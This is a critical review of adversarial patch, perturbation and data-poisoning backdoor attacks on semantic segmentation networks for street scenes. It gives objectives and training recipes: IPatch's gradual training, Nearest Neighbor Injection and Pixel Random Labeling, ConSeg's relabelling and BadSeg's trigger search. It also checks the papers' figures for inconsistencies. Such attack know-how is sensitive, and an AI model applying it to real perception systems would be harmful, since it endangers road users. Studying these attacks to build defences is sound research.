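| PSPNet | 90% / 0.00 | 73% / 0.14 | 60% / 0.24 | 23% / 0.55 |
| PSANet | 90% / 0.00 | 71% / 0.11 | 65% / 0.13 | 47% / 0.29 |
| DANet | 90% / 0.00 | 81% / 0.13 | 43% / 0.48 | 10% / 0.80 |
| DRN | 86% / 0.02 | 22% / 0.38 | 3% / 0.73 | 1% / 0.94 |

The published version repeats the preprint's figures. The images are 1,024 pixels wide, so 100 pixels is about a tenth of the width. At that distance the attack had almost no effect on FCN, but it gave the target label to well over half the dynamic pixels on PSPNet and PSANet. At 150 pixels it still relabelled nearly half of them on PSANet. FCN's mIoU of 1.00 at 150 pixels is what one would expect if all the noise lay outside its limited receptive field.

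These rates understate the disruption, because a pixel counts only if it takes the label the attacker wanted. According to the supplement to Nakka and Salzmann's preprint, 97 per cent of the dynamic pixels on PSANet changed to some other label at 100 pixels, and 75 per cent at 150. On PSPNet the shares were 86 and 35 per cent. The noise did not scramble the whole map, since 97 to 98 per cent of the pixels that the attacker wanted to leave alone kept their labels on these two networks.

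The noise was stronger than the paper's description of its attacks as "imperceptible" suggests. In the tests at 50 to 150 pixels, the largest change to any colour value averaged between 0.25 and 0.47 across the five networks, or a quarter to almost half of the full range. But strong noise doesn't seem to have been necessary on PSANet. Nakka and Salzmann also ran an $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the overall noise, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. At 100 pixels this measure was 9.4, compared with 33.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the $\ell_2$ attack still relabelled 66 per cent of the dynamic pixels.

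The paper's main table and supplement give different $\ell_2$ results for PSPNet. In both versions of the paper, the main table gives a success rate of 23 per cent at 100 pixels and zero at 150, whereas the supplement gives 56 and 20 per cent. The main table's entry for 100 pixels is identical to the $\ell_\infty$ entry for 150 pixels, so a copying error is likely. The supplement's figures also fit better with the other results. The main table alone would suggest that PSPNet's vulnerability at long range depends on strong noise, which is probably wrong.

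A larger problem with the table is that distance and area change together. As $d$ grows, the attacker loses all the static pixels near the traffic and has fewer left to alter. Neither version reports how many remain, but the noise on FCN allows a rough estimate. Its largest change was the same at 50 and 150 pixels, while its $\ell_2$ size fell from 43.4 to 22.2. If the typical change per pixel stayed the same, the area must have shrunk to about a quarter. The decline along each row therefore reflects both the greater distance and the smaller area. Comparing networks at the same $d$ reduces this problem, because all of them were attacked on the same images with the same minimum distance. The permitted pixels could still differ, since Nakka and Salzmann located the traffic from each network's own predicted labels.

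### Context or accuracy

Nakka and Salzmann's data only partly support their conclusion that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. DANet and FCN had almost the same mIoU on clean images (0.67 and 0.66), but at a distance of 100 pixels the attack succeeded on 43 per cent of the dynamic pixels for DANet and on none for FCN. DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN and slightly more vulnerable.

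The supplement adds a sixth network, a U-Net, which fits the summary even less well. Nakka and Salzmann trained it themselves, and it reached an mIoU of only 0.337 on clean images, about half that of the others. At 150 pixels the attack succeeded on 47 per cent of its dynamic pixels, the same as on PSANet. A U-Net has no pooling pyramid or attention, but its shrinking stage lets each label draw on a wide area. A poorly trained network may also be easy to fool for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that vulnerability at a distance depends on how widely a network gathers information, and that gathering it more widely improves accuracy only when the network learns to use it well.

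In the supplement, Nakka and Salzmann also examined where in the network the error arises. For each class, they computed the average features that clean training images produce at several layers. Then, for each position in attacked images, they found the class whose average was closest to the features there. In their examples from PSPNet and PSANet, the features moved towards the false label in the final layers, and those in the context module were far from the average of any class. This is what one would expect if the context module carried the disturbance to the car. However, the evidence is only a few illustrations, and nobody removed the context module from an attacked network to see whether its labels recovered.

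### Searching for the most sensitive places

A physical attacker can't cover half a street with noise. Nakka and Salzmann therefore looked for the smallest set of places that would still fool the network. They cut the static area into tiles, 60 by 120 pixels each on Cityscapes, and write $M_t$ for the mask that marks tile $t$. With $J_{\text{attack}}$ for the two-part objective described earlier, which rewards false labels on the traffic and unchanged labels elsewhere, the search becomes

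$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert M_t \odot \delta \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \;+\; J_{\text{attack}}.$$

The middle term keeps the noise faint. The first, the group-sparsity term, adds up the size of the noise in each tile without squaring it. If two tiles each hold noise of size 1, this term equals 1 + 1 = 2. If one tile holds noise of size $\sqrt{2}$ and the other holds none, it equals only about 1.41, although the middle term has the same value in both cases. The optimiser can therefore reduce the group-sparsity term by emptying whole tiles and concentrating the noise where it does most to change the labels.

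The search has two stages. In the first, a large $\lambda_2$ (100 on Cityscapes) concentrates the noise in a limited number of tiles. Nakka and Salzmann then keep only the tiles with the most noise, enough to cover a chosen share of the static area, and optimise again without the penalty ($\lambda_2 = 0$).

When the attacker was limited to a quarter of the static area, the targeted ASR was 78 per cent on PSANet, 70 on PSPNet, 64 on DANet, 23 on DRN and 12 on FCN. With only 5 per cent of the static area, it fell to 44 per cent on PSANet, 21 on PSPNet and DANet, 4.5 on DRN and 1 on FCN. Dynamic objects cover roughly 14 per cent of these images, so 5 per cent of the rest is about three tiles.

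From this result Nakka and Salzmann conclude that an attacker could use a small sticker in a fixed position to make moving objects disappear from the network's output. The experiment partly supports this. The noise in those few tiles was faint, averaging around 5 of 255 brightness steps by a rough calculation from its reported size, and a printed sticker could use the full range of colours. But they computed the noise and chose its position for a single image, and passing traffic would never reproduce that image exactly. They also set no minimum distance between the tiles and the traffic, so the best tiles may have touched the cars. The distance test used large areas far away, while the tile search used small areas at any distance. Neither tested a small area far away, such as a poster on a distant wall.

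They repeated the search on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, altering the background to change the labels of the objects. (The preprint's table mistakenly repeats the Cityscapes figures, and the published version corrects it.) When the attacker could alter 5 per cent of the background, the success rate was 69 per cent on PSANet and 12 per cent on FCN. PSANet's rate rose to 80 per cent with 10 per cent of the background, but fell to 68 per cent with 25 per cent. Extra room shouldn't lower the success rate, because the attacker can leave some of it unused. Either the optimiser missed better solutions or the penalty on the size of the noise limited the attack, so the smaller rates in these experiments may underestimate what an attacker could do.

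### One patch for every image

Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch, fixed in the centre of every image, is also noise. Each colour value may differ from the original by up to 0.3, so the scene remains partly visible through the patch. The table shows the share of all pixels that changed label in the Cityscapes images, for four patch sizes.

| Network | 1.0% of image | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
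| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |

On FCN, the affected area was consistently about twice the size of the patch, which matches the example images, where the changed labels are in and around the patch. On PSANet, a patch covering 2.3 per cent of the image changed 60 per cent of the labels. Even if every label beneath the patch changed, more than 57 per cent of the image must have changed outside it. These changes can't all be close to the patch, so the experiment is strong evidence that perturbing a small region can change labels far from it.

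Nakka and Salzmann conclude that both PSANet and PSPNet are vulnerable at 2.3 per cent, but the figures support this only for PSANet. At that size, the patch changed 11 per cent of the labels on PSPNet, about as many as on DANet (10 per cent) and DRN (8 per cent), which they do not single out. PSPNet becomes highly vulnerable only with larger patches.

PSPNet's steep rise fits the earlier argument about dilution, since a patch nine times the size of the smallest has far more weight in its averages. PSANet's attention could give even a small patch a large weight, but DANet also uses attention and resisted small patches well, so attention alone doesn't explain PSANet's result. The limit on the noise may matter too. The Pisa group's smallest patch covered about 2 per cent of the image and could take any colour. It more than halved PSPNet's mIoU in their strongest digital test. The group scored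 it against the correct labels rather than the network's own earlier output, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but PSPNet is probably less safe at this size than the 11 per cent suggests.

Even for PSANet, the result depends on the images. On PASCAL VOC, the 2.3 per cent patch changed 8 per cent of the labels on PSANet and 7 per cent on FCN. A 1 per cent patch changed slightly more labels on FCN (6 per cent) than on PSANet (4 per cent). A clear gap appeared only when the patch covered at least 4 per cent of the image. At 4 per cent, it changed 28 per cent of the labels on PSANet and 10 per cent on FCN. Cityscapes images all show a street from behind a windscreen, with the road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, while PASCAL VOC photographs have no common layout. Context may be easier to exploit with a single pattern when it is nearly the same in every image, although Nakka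 and Salzmann didn't test that explanation.

### A patch aimed at a chosen spot

The universal patch spreads errors without controlling what they are. Mirsky, who works at Ben-Gurion University, wanted to choose the error as well as cause it at a distance. The attacker picks a location in the image and a class, then optimises a patch elsewhere until the network assigns that class to that location. In his main example, a patch off to one side makes the network label part of the road as pavement. He also made a network label a slice of bread as a tree in the shape of a conference logo. He calls these patches remote adversarial patches, and his own version IPatch.

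Write $S$ for the segmentation network and $A(x, P, l, s)$ for the image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted in at location $l$ and scale $s$. The mask $m$ is one at the chosen location for the chosen class and zero everywhere else, and $t$ is the pattern of probabilities the attacker wants there. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the attacker looks for

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(S(A(x, P, l, s)) \odot m,\; t\big)\Big].$$

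Mirsky's objective averages over images, locations and scales, as in standard EOT. Unlike Nakka and Salzmann's objective, it uses a mask that discards every label outside the chosen location. The whole patch can then be optimised for one spot, but changes to other labels are not penalised. Mirsky reports that the patch is highly noticeable in the resulting label maps. When he also optimised the patch to keep all the other labels unchanged, it had less influence at a distance.

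For busy street scenes he chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $y_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to entry $i$ and the wanted values $t_i$ are all zeros and ones, it simplifies to

$$\sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{y_i} = -\sum_{i:\,t_i=1} \log y_i.$$

Mirsky found that most alternatives to the divergence, including cross-entropy, took too long or got stuck. He suggests that the divergence makes it easier for the optimiser to exploit nearby features. But in its simplified form, the divergence equals the cross-entropy at the chosen location, so the advantage more likely came from how he implemented the two losses.

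A patch that must work in many positions on many images is hard to optimise from a random start, so Mirsky makes the task harder gradually. Training begins with the patch near one position, and the permitted radius grows by a pixel whenever the patch stops improving or a time limit passes. After each increase, the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) starts low and rises again. He tested this on 70,000 street images from the BDD100K dataset, with a patch meant to turn the centre of the image into "tree" from any position within 500 pixels. In this test, the radius grew whenever the success rate reached 25 per cent. Training reached the full radius in about an hour and soon outperformed ordinary EOT by a margin of 35 per cent.

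The method rests on the same idea as Nakka and Salzmann's attack. According to Mirsky, the patch imitates features that normally accompany the chosen class, as water accompanies a boat. In his tests, a patch could not make a segmentation network produce distant objects on a blank image, which suggests that the effect depends on the rest of the scene. He also found it easier to extend an existing region, such as a car, than to create an isolated one. Some of the distant errors may therefore begin at a boundary close to the chosen spot, where the patch changes a classification that was already uncertain.

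### How far IPatch reached

Mirsky trained 37 networks on CamVid, a set of street scenes at 360×480 pixels. Each network combines one of eight encoders, which extract features, with one of five architectures (Unet++, Linknet, FPN, PSPNet and PAN), which turn the features into label maps. PAN worked with only five of the encoders, so there are 37 networks rather than 40.

Mirsky first optimised a separate patch for each image, against an FPN network. The standard patch was 80 pixels square, about 3.5 per cent of the image, and the target was a 20-by-20-pixel square near the centre. Their listed positions are about 120 pixels apart. If these mark the centres of the two squares, their nearest edges were about 70 pixels apart. An attack counted as a success if the network assigned the chosen class to at least 80 per cent of the target. Mirsky left out images that already contained that class.

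Under these conditions, the attack succeeded in about 65 per cent of images when the target class was building and 50 per cent when it was tree. Without the patch, the network hardly ever placed either class at that spot. Patches needed to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to work on an image of this size, and nearly all attacks succeeded at 100 pixels. As Mirsky moved the patch from near the centre towards the bottom right corner, it stayed highly effective for about 62 per cent of the way, after which the success rates for tree and sky dropped sharply. Success also depended on whether the chosen class was plausible at the target location. The patch could turn almost any spot below the horizon into road, but it rarely turned the top centre of the image into building.

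Mirsky then trained one patch per class with gradual EOT, at widths of 50 to 80 pixels and at random positions in the bottom right quarter. On new images, the patch for tree succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the patch for building 25 per cent, while the patch for car failed. The result for tree is odd because patches made for single images succeeded only 50 per cent of the time, and a patch made for one image should do at least as well on that image as a patch made for hundreds. The 50 per cent probably understates what the attack could do, since Mirsky stopped each single-image optimisation after three minutes and notes that many patches were still improving.

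The headline figure of 93 per cent is the average over four classes for the most vulnerable network. Mirsky doesn't tie it to a particular experiment. It probably comes from his comparison of 32 networks, which used only ten images per class, with a patch made for each. The charts for that comparison show the networks' average confidence in the false label, not success rates. FPN and Unet++ were the most susceptible architectures and PSPNet the least. This is hard to reconcile with Nakka and Salzmann's results, in which PSPNet was among the easiest networks to fool from a distance. But Mirsky didn't include a plain FCN, so his ranking can't show whether pooling makes PSPNet more vulnerable.

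Patches trained on the FPN network also had some effect on the other 36 networks. Mirsky gives success rates of 11 to 37 per cent in his results section and up to 25.3 per cent in his introduction. He argues that because a car's camera takes at least 30 frames a second, a patch with these odds would very likely succeed at some point as the car drives by. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fails in one will usually fail in the next.

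### Pixel values that no image can hold

The two versions of Mirsky's paper differ on clipping, which affects all of these numbers. In an ordinary digital image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. An optimiser will go outside this range if that lowers the loss, so researchers usually clip the values, resetting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. The preprint mentions clipping only near the end, in a remark that patches perform better without it. A reader could easily assume that the main results come from clipped patches and that the remark describes a side experiment.

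The journal version, Mirsky's *IPatch* (2023), corrects that impression. Its abstract describes the analysis as "without pixel clipping", and its method section explains that Mirsky left clipping out to learn how far a patch's influence can extend. The experiments and headline figures are the same as in the preprint. The conclusion attaches the same condition to the patch's robustness, its success on new scenes and its effect on object detectors, where Mirsky had reported that a patch made YOLOv3 find a non-existent person in the road 85 per cent of the time. The single-image tests, the universal patches, the comparison of networks, the transfer results and the 93 per cent figure therefore all involve unclipped patches. Neither version gives a success rate for a clipped patch, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain.

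Mirsky also does not report how far the values went outside the valid range, but his settings allowed them to go far. For single images he used the Adamax optimiser with a learning rate of 2.5, and each Adamax step changes a value by at most roughly the learning rate. He writes that a patch for one image in one position takes 100 to 1,000 rounds to converge. A value that kept moving in the same direction could therefore change by 250 to 2,500 units, and the valid range spans only 255. If the network took its input on a smaller scale, as many do, the values could leave the range even sooner.

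A patch with such values can't be stored unchanged as an ordinary image. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 300 and 900, an 8-bit file clips both to 255, which erases the difference between them that the network was responding to. Printing and photographing the patch impose similar limits. Paper can't reflect less than no light, so negative values can't be printed, and a camera records anything brighter than its maximum as the maximum. An attacker could keep the original numbers in a file of decimal values and feed them straight into the network, but, as the Pisa group pointed out, someone with that much access to a car's computer has easier ways to interfere with it. None of this would apply to a patch whose values stayed within the range, but Mirsky doesn't identify any that did.

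The missing limit on pixel values matters especially for claims about distance, because extreme features help a small patch overcome the dilution that averaging causes, and clipping restricts how extreme those features can become. A pattern that alternates between −1,000 and 1,255 has almost nine times the contrast of one that alternates between 0 and 255, which is the strongest contrast a real image can contain. Mirsky similarly explains in the preprint that larger inputs saturate the network's units and let the patch exploit weaker contextual connections. A distant patch depends on those connections, so clipping could reduce its effect more than that of a patch on the object itself.

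Mirsky's results do show that distant pixels can influence a prediction in many architectures, and that an optimiser can use this influence to push the prediction towards a chosen label. Nakka and Salzmann's experiments are better evidence that valid pixel values can have this effect, because they limited the noise and, in the tile search, also kept the attacked image within the valid range. To test whether a patch like IPatch can do the same, Mirsky proposes combining his gradual training with clipping to the range from 0 to 255, but he leaves that experiment to future work in the journal version.

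## The view that a model can be trained to obey a distant trigger

A patch attacker takes the network as it is, whereas a backdoor attacker first chooses a trigger and then uses training to make the network respond to it. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, pasted a small picture of Hello Kitty into street scenes and trained a network to label cars as road whenever the picture appeared. With their best method, the attack worked almost as well when the picture was 120 to 150 pixels from the nearest car as when it was right beside one.

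### How poisoned labels link two places in an image

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its total loss over all the training images. When some of those images are poisoned, the total has two parts, which Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, write as

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\theta),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x^t,y^t)\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x^t;\theta),\,y^t\big).$$

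Here $M(x;\theta)$ is the label map that a network with weights $\theta$ produces for image $x$. The first sum covers the clean images $D_c$ and their correct annotations. The second covers the poisoned images $D_t$, in which the attacker has pasted the trigger and relabeled every car pixel as road.

The cars look the same in both parts, so only the trigger tells the network which label to give. Suppose 5 per cent of the car pixels in the training set carry the label road. A network that ignores the trigger can do no better than give each car pixel a probability of 0.95 for car and 0.05 for road. Its average loss on those pixels is then

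$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20,$$

and it still labels every car as car. A network that detects the trigger and carries that information to the car pixels can get both kinds of image right, which brings the loss close to zero. Training therefore favours weights that make a car's label depend on something elsewhere in the picture. With only 1 per cent of the pixels poisoned, the possible saving is about 0.06, which may be one reason why backdoors are weaker when the attacker poisons fewer images.

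Even if a model is trained to respond to a distant trigger, the trigger can change the labels of a car's pixels only if it lies within their receptive field. Within that field, training can strengthen long-range influences, which a patch attacker cannot do because the model is already trained.

### Two earlier attacks

One of the two predecessors that Lan and colleagues describe is the Hidden Backdoor Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2021. Its trigger was a black line across the top of the image. In a street scene the top edge is usually well away from the cars, so even in this early attack the trigger did not need to touch them, although it always stayed in the same place. When Lan and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a line 8 pixels deep, it relabelled 35 per cent of car pixels. The Hello Kitty trigger relabelled 62 per cent with the same share of poisoned images, although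 the line covers almost three times as much of the picture. Abbasi and colleagues compare their attack with a version of Li's that uses an ordinary part of the scene, such as a building, as its trigger.

In the object-free attack that Mao and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker chooses the victim after training by putting the trigger on whichever object the network should mislabel. This is a direct attack because the trigger sits on the object it affects, so its success can't show how far a trigger's effect reaches.

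### Hello Kitty on the pavement

Lan and colleagues wanted an attack that could work on a street, so they required a trigger that anyone could print, never placed it on the victim, and varied its position from image to image. On Cityscapes the trigger is 55 pixels square, about 0.6 per cent of a 512×1,024 image. They ran most of their tests on DeepLabV3, which uses side-by-side atrous filters and pools over the whole image.

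In the baseline version, the attacker pastes the trigger at a random position inside a single region that isn't a car, such as a stretch of pavement, and relabels all the cars as road. The success rate is the share of car pixels that the trained network labels as road when every test image contains the trigger. On a cleanly trained network, the rate was 0.13 per cent, so the trigger had no noticeable effect by itself. Poisoning 5 per cent of the training images raised it to 62 per cent, and poisoning 20 per cent raised it to 93 per cent. Poisoning 5 per cent barely changed accuracy on clean images, where mIoU fell from 0.736 to 0.732.

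Some of their side experiments show that triggers behave differently from patches. A patch usually does most damage on or beside the object, but a trigger placed on the cars succeeded 62 per cent of the time, the same rate as one placed elsewhere. The trigger's design also hardly mattered, as an Apple logo and a conference logo worked only slightly better than Hello Kitty.

Larger triggers worked better. With 10 per cent of the images poisoned, a trigger 25 pixels wide succeeded on less than 1 per cent of car pixels, one 30 pixels wide on 14 per cent and one 55 pixels wide on 73 per cent. This could limit the attack outdoors, where a distant poster fills few pixels. But each network was apparently trained and tested with a trigger of one size, and a network that has learned a large trigger might still recognise it when it appears smaller.

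### Near placement and random labels

Lan and colleagues propose two ways to strengthen the baseline. In Nearest Neighbor Injection, the attacker puts the trigger as close as possible to a car in each poisoned image. They measure the distance from the trigger's centre $T_c$ to the closest pixel $p$ in the set of car pixels $V$:

$$\min_{p \in V} \lVert T_c - p \rVert_2.$$

The attacker calculates this distance for every position in the image that isn't on a car, discards positions more than 60 pixels away, and picks the remaining position with the smallest distance. Placing the trigger close to the cars is meant to help the network learn to connect the two.

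The other method, Pixel Random Labeling, is for attackers who can't count on getting near the cars. The trigger stays at a random position, as in the baseline, but in each poisoned image the attacker also relabels 50,000 pixels outside the cars, nearly a tenth of the picture. Each pixel gets a random class from those present in that image, so a few pixels in the middle of a tree might be labeled road or sidewalk.

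It isn't obvious why scattered wrong labels should help a distant trigger. Lan and colleagues argue that they force the network to use more of the image, and a short calculation shows how this could work. Let $q$ be the share of pixels with random labels and $K$ the number of classes in the image. The network can't know which pixels the attacker picked, so the lowest loss comes from giving a pixel's original class the probability

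$$1 - q + \frac{q}{K}$$

and every other class in the image $q/K$. With $q = 0.1$ and ten classes, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The original class still wins easily, which explains why the label map stays accurate. But to get the small probabilities right, the network must know which classes appear elsewhere in the picture. Training therefore rewards it for gathering information from the whole image, and a distant trigger could make use of the same connections.

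Their comparison of different label choices only partly supports this. Success fell when they gave the selected pixels a blank label or one fixed class, neither of which requires information from the rest of the image to predict. But success also rose when they drew labels from all the classes in the dataset, once about 30,000 pixels were affected, although the network's accuracy suffered more. A network can predict those labels equally well without information from the rest of the image.

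Another possible explanation is that training strengthens the trigger's influence across the whole map. The random labels occur only in images that contain the trigger, so detecting it helps the network predict labels everywhere. This would explain the result with labels from the whole dataset, but not why a fixed class failed. Lan and colleagues didn't measure whether the network's effective receptive field had grown, and Abbasi and colleagues object that the rationale for the method "remains unexplained".

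### How success changes with distance

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of distance by placing the trigger at a controlled range from the nearest car. The table gives the percentage of car pixels that DeepLabV3 labelled as road after training on Cityscapes with 5 per cent of the images (about 149 of 2,975) poisoned.

| Training method | 0–60 pixels | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
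| Baseline (random placement) | 62 | 62 | 61 | 55 |
| Nearest Neighbor Injection | 82 | 57 | 50 | 46 |
| Pixel Random Labeling | 92 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Both methods together | 94 | 60 | 53 | 46 |

The furthest band is about an eighth to a seventh of the image's width from the car. The trigger extends 27 pixels from its centre, so it may touch a car in the first band. The success rate counts every car in the image, including some that are further from the trigger than the band. No car in the last band was nearer than 120 pixels, so Pixel Random Labeling must have changed cars at that distance or more.

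None of the patch experiments described above did this with such a small picture and ordinary colour values. DeepLabV3's structure evidently allows 0.6 per cent of the image to determine the labels of cars at this range, once the model has been trained to respond that way.

The three single methods used the same type of network and the same trigger, and differed only in their poisoned training data. Nearest Neighbor Injection was the second-best method close to the cars but the worst of the three beyond 60 pixels. With 1 per cent of the images poisoned, its success rate fell from 55 per cent in the nearest band to 9 per cent in the furthest, while Pixel Random Labeling's fell from 67 to 65 per cent. The steep decline with near placement therefore comes from the training data, not the architecture.

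Lan and colleagues credit Pixel Random Labeling with making the attack robust to distance, but the baseline was already fairly robust, losing only 7 points between the first distance band and the last. The random labels added about 30 points in every band up to 120 pixels, and 36 in the last. Random placement probably explains most of the robustness, because it trains the network on triggers at many distances from cars. The random labels probably mainly make the backdoor stronger.

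This also helps explain why combining the two methods fails at a distance. The combined method uses near placement, so nearly every poisoned image has a trigger right next to a car. Lan and colleagues suspect that the network learns this short-range connection first and then relies mainly on it. Once that connection fits most of the poisoned labels, learning a longer one would reduce the loss only slightly. Other cars in the same images still provide some examples at longer range, which may be why success doesn't fall to zero. The random labels may encourage the network to use wider context, but they can't replace training examples in which the trigger is far from the car.

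The evidence is narrower than the paper suggests. An appendix repeats the distance test on PSPNet, on the transformer SegFormer and on the PASCAL VOC photographs, and the pattern appears to hold in each case, but many of the figures are almost exact multiples of the DeepLabV3 results. With 1 per cent poisoning, the baseline's four rates are 27.65, 26.26, 24.37 and 24.02 on DeepLabV3, and 37.74, 35.84, 33.26 and 32.79 on PSPNet. Each PSPNet figure is 1.365 times its counterpart. The SegFormer figures are all about 2.296 times the DeepLabV3 ones. The PASCAL VOC figures are also multiples, although those tests used different images and distance bands.

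Separate experiments are unlikely to produce such constant ratios, and the paper doesn't explain them. The appendix also lists identical results for Pixel Random Labeling at 5 and 10 per cent poisoning, and its 5 per cent results contradict those in the main table. These extra results are therefore poor evidence that other networks behave the same way. The DeepLabV3 figures in the table above are averages over three repeated tests for each of the single methods, with standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points.

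The success rates the paper reports without giving a distance need similar care. For DeepLabV3, they match the rates for the 0–60 band to two decimal places, so they probably come from tests with triggers close to the cars.

### A printed trigger near real cars

Lan and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors. They printed Hello Kitty on a sheet 841 millimetres square and put it on roads, trees and roadside posts. They filmed each scene with and without the sheet, from similar angles, and extracted 265 frames. Nobody had annotated these scenes, so they used the output of a cleanly trained DeepLabV3 as the correct labels. To create the attacker's target labels, they changed "car" to "road" in that output.

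With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, the baseline relabelled 60 per cent of car pixels, and Nearest Neighbor Injection and Pixel Random Labeling each relabelled about 64 per cent. The backdoored networks otherwise agreed closely with the clean one (mIoU of 0.88 to 0.90), so the sheet probably caused the change, rather than the networks becoming worse at recognising cars. In the paper's example, the sheet hangs on a tree and a car parked at the roadside disappears from the label map.

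The improved methods lost most of their advantage outdoors. In the digital tests at the same poisoning rate, the baseline had reached 72 per cent, near placement 87 and random labelling 95. The printed trigger varied in size and lighting from frame to frame, while the trigger in training was always the same size. If the network sometimes failed to recognise the printed trigger, a stronger connection between trigger and car could not help in those frames. That would explain why the three methods performed similarly outdoors.

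The paper doesn't give the distance from the sheet to the cars or from the camera to the sheet in this test. The test shows that a printed trigger can relabel cars it isn't attached to, but not that random labelling keeps its long-range advantage in the real world. Because the 265 frames come from videos, the number of separate scenes matters more than the number of frames, but the paper doesn't report it.

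### Ordinary objects as triggers

A large picture of Hello Kitty at the roadside is easy to notice, and so are training images with one pasted in. In ConSeg, Abbasi and colleagues therefore use an object that belongs in a street scene, a cut-out motorcycle. They paste it into training images with its correct label, then relabel the victims (riders, in their main Cityscapes tests) as road.

They believe that this simple relabelling makes the backdoor hard to learn because it contradicts what the network knows about context. Road normally lies next to sidewalks and cars, and a piece of road in the shape of a rider doesn't fit that pattern. Their aim is to change the annotation so that the victim's surroundings resemble those of the target class. Write $\bar{y}_v$ for the original annotation around the victim, $\bar{y}_v^*$ for the doctored version and $\bar{y}_t^*$ for the annotation around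 the target class. The attacker would like to find

$$\min_{\bar{y}_v^*}\; \lVert \bar{y}_v^* - \bar{y}_t^* \rVert + \lambda_3 \lVert \bar{y}_v^* - \bar{y}_v \rVert.$$

The first term makes the victim's context look like the target's, and the second keeps the changes small. In practice, ConSeg takes a shortcut. It finds the five classes that appear most often in images with road, which on Cityscapes are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain, and assigns each class's label to four random pixels. These 20 pixels all lie inside the victim, although the formula concerns the area around it.

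Abbasi and colleagues report that ConSeg improves on the version of Li's attack by 15.55 per cent. Averaged over six networks and three datasets, success rises from 83.5 to 97.8 per cent, a gain of 14.3 points. ConSeg's average is only 3.7 points above Hello Kitty's 94.1 per cent, and Hello Kitty does slightly better on Cityscapes, so ConSeg's main advantage is that its trigger looks ordinary.

They also trained networks with and without the 20 changed pixels, keeping everything else the same, and success was higher with the changed pixels in every case. But they didn't try 20 random labels from unrelated classes. Since random labels also helped in Lan and colleagues' attack, the gain might come from label noise in general and have little to do with the context of road.

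Abbasi and colleagues claim that ConSeg "does not depend on the trigger's position or distance". They tested this by moving the motorcycle 155 to 293 pixels from its position in training, in images 256 pixels square. Success stayed between 94 and 99 per cent, though at 230 pixels only two test images had room for the motorcycle. But a motorcycle moved 293 pixels from its old position may end up right beside a rider, so the test does not measure the relevant distance, which is between the motorcycle and the rider.

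In another test, they trained with the trigger on unlabelled parts of the image, then moved it to other surfaces. Success ranged from 89 per cent on road to 96 per cent on buildings. Riders often appear in front of buildings in the camera image, so a trigger on a building isn't necessarily far from the rider, and this test doesn't show that a distant trigger works either.

They also doubt the range of the Hello Kitty attack, which they say typically affects only the victim closest to the trigger, and they illustrate this with a photograph of several people. That may happen in some images, or with near placement in particular, but it can't be the rule for Pixel Random Labeling. Street scenes often contain several cars, so a method that changed only the nearest one would rarely reach 91 per cent of all car pixels.

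Abbasi and colleagues end their paper by suggesting, as an idea for future work, that attackers could place triggers in distant regions. They take the idea from patch attacks, among which they include AdvSPADE, which they describe as generating patches adapted to the image. But Lan and colleagues had already placed triggers at controlled distances two years earlier, and Abbasi and colleagues mention the long-distance scenario when they summarise that work.

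None of these studies tested a natural trigger at controlled distances. That would mean pasting the motorcycle at, say, 50, 100 and 150 pixels from the nearest rider and reporting success at each distance. A natural trigger might do worse than Hello Kitty at long range, because the network also has to distinguish it from the other objects that belong in a street.

It's also unclear what the network learns to detect. ConSeg still worked when Abbasi and colleagues replaced the training motorcycle with other motorcycles, including some from a different dataset, which suggests that the network responds to motorcycles in general. But the clean Cityscapes images contain real motorcycles, and the riders in those images keep their correct labels. A network that labelled every rider near a motorcycle as road would get these images wrong. The network may therefore have learned to recognise signs of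 pasting, such as an unnatural edge or an implausible position. Abbasi and colleagues don't report how often real motorcycles set off the backdoor, and they didn't test the attack outdoors. If the network relies on signs of pasting, a real motorcycle parked across the street from the victim wouldn't trigger the backdoor.

### Triggers that stay on their victims

Zhang and colleagues made the widest survey of what segmentation backdoors can do, and mostly put their triggers on the thing whose label they wanted to change. They divide attacks by whether the victim and target are objects, such as cars, or background, such as road. They add two finer types, one that relabels only selected objects and one that works only under a condition, in their case that the car is red. The table gives the success rates for the ConvNeXt-T network on BDD100K street images.

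| Attack type | Example | Position of the trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | Centre of the car | 94% |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | Centre of the car | 94% |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | On the background | 98% |
| Background to background | Sidewalk becomes road | Several, on the sidewalk | 93% |
| Instance-level | One car becomes road | On that car | 91% |
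| Conditional | Red car becomes road | On the red car | 92% |

Success in the instance-level row counts only the selected car, and in the background-to-object row only the area where the false car should appear.

Their method, BadSeg, chooses the trigger by optimisation. The attacker first trains a substitute network on similar data, then searches for the best shape, size, position, number and opacity. Each of these has a short list of options, and an attacker can't follow a gradient from one separate option to another. BadSeg gets round this by mixing the options. If $\xi_i$ is the current probability of option $i$, the option's weight in the mixture is

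$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp\big((G_i + \log \xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((G_j + \log \xi_j)/\tau\big)},$$

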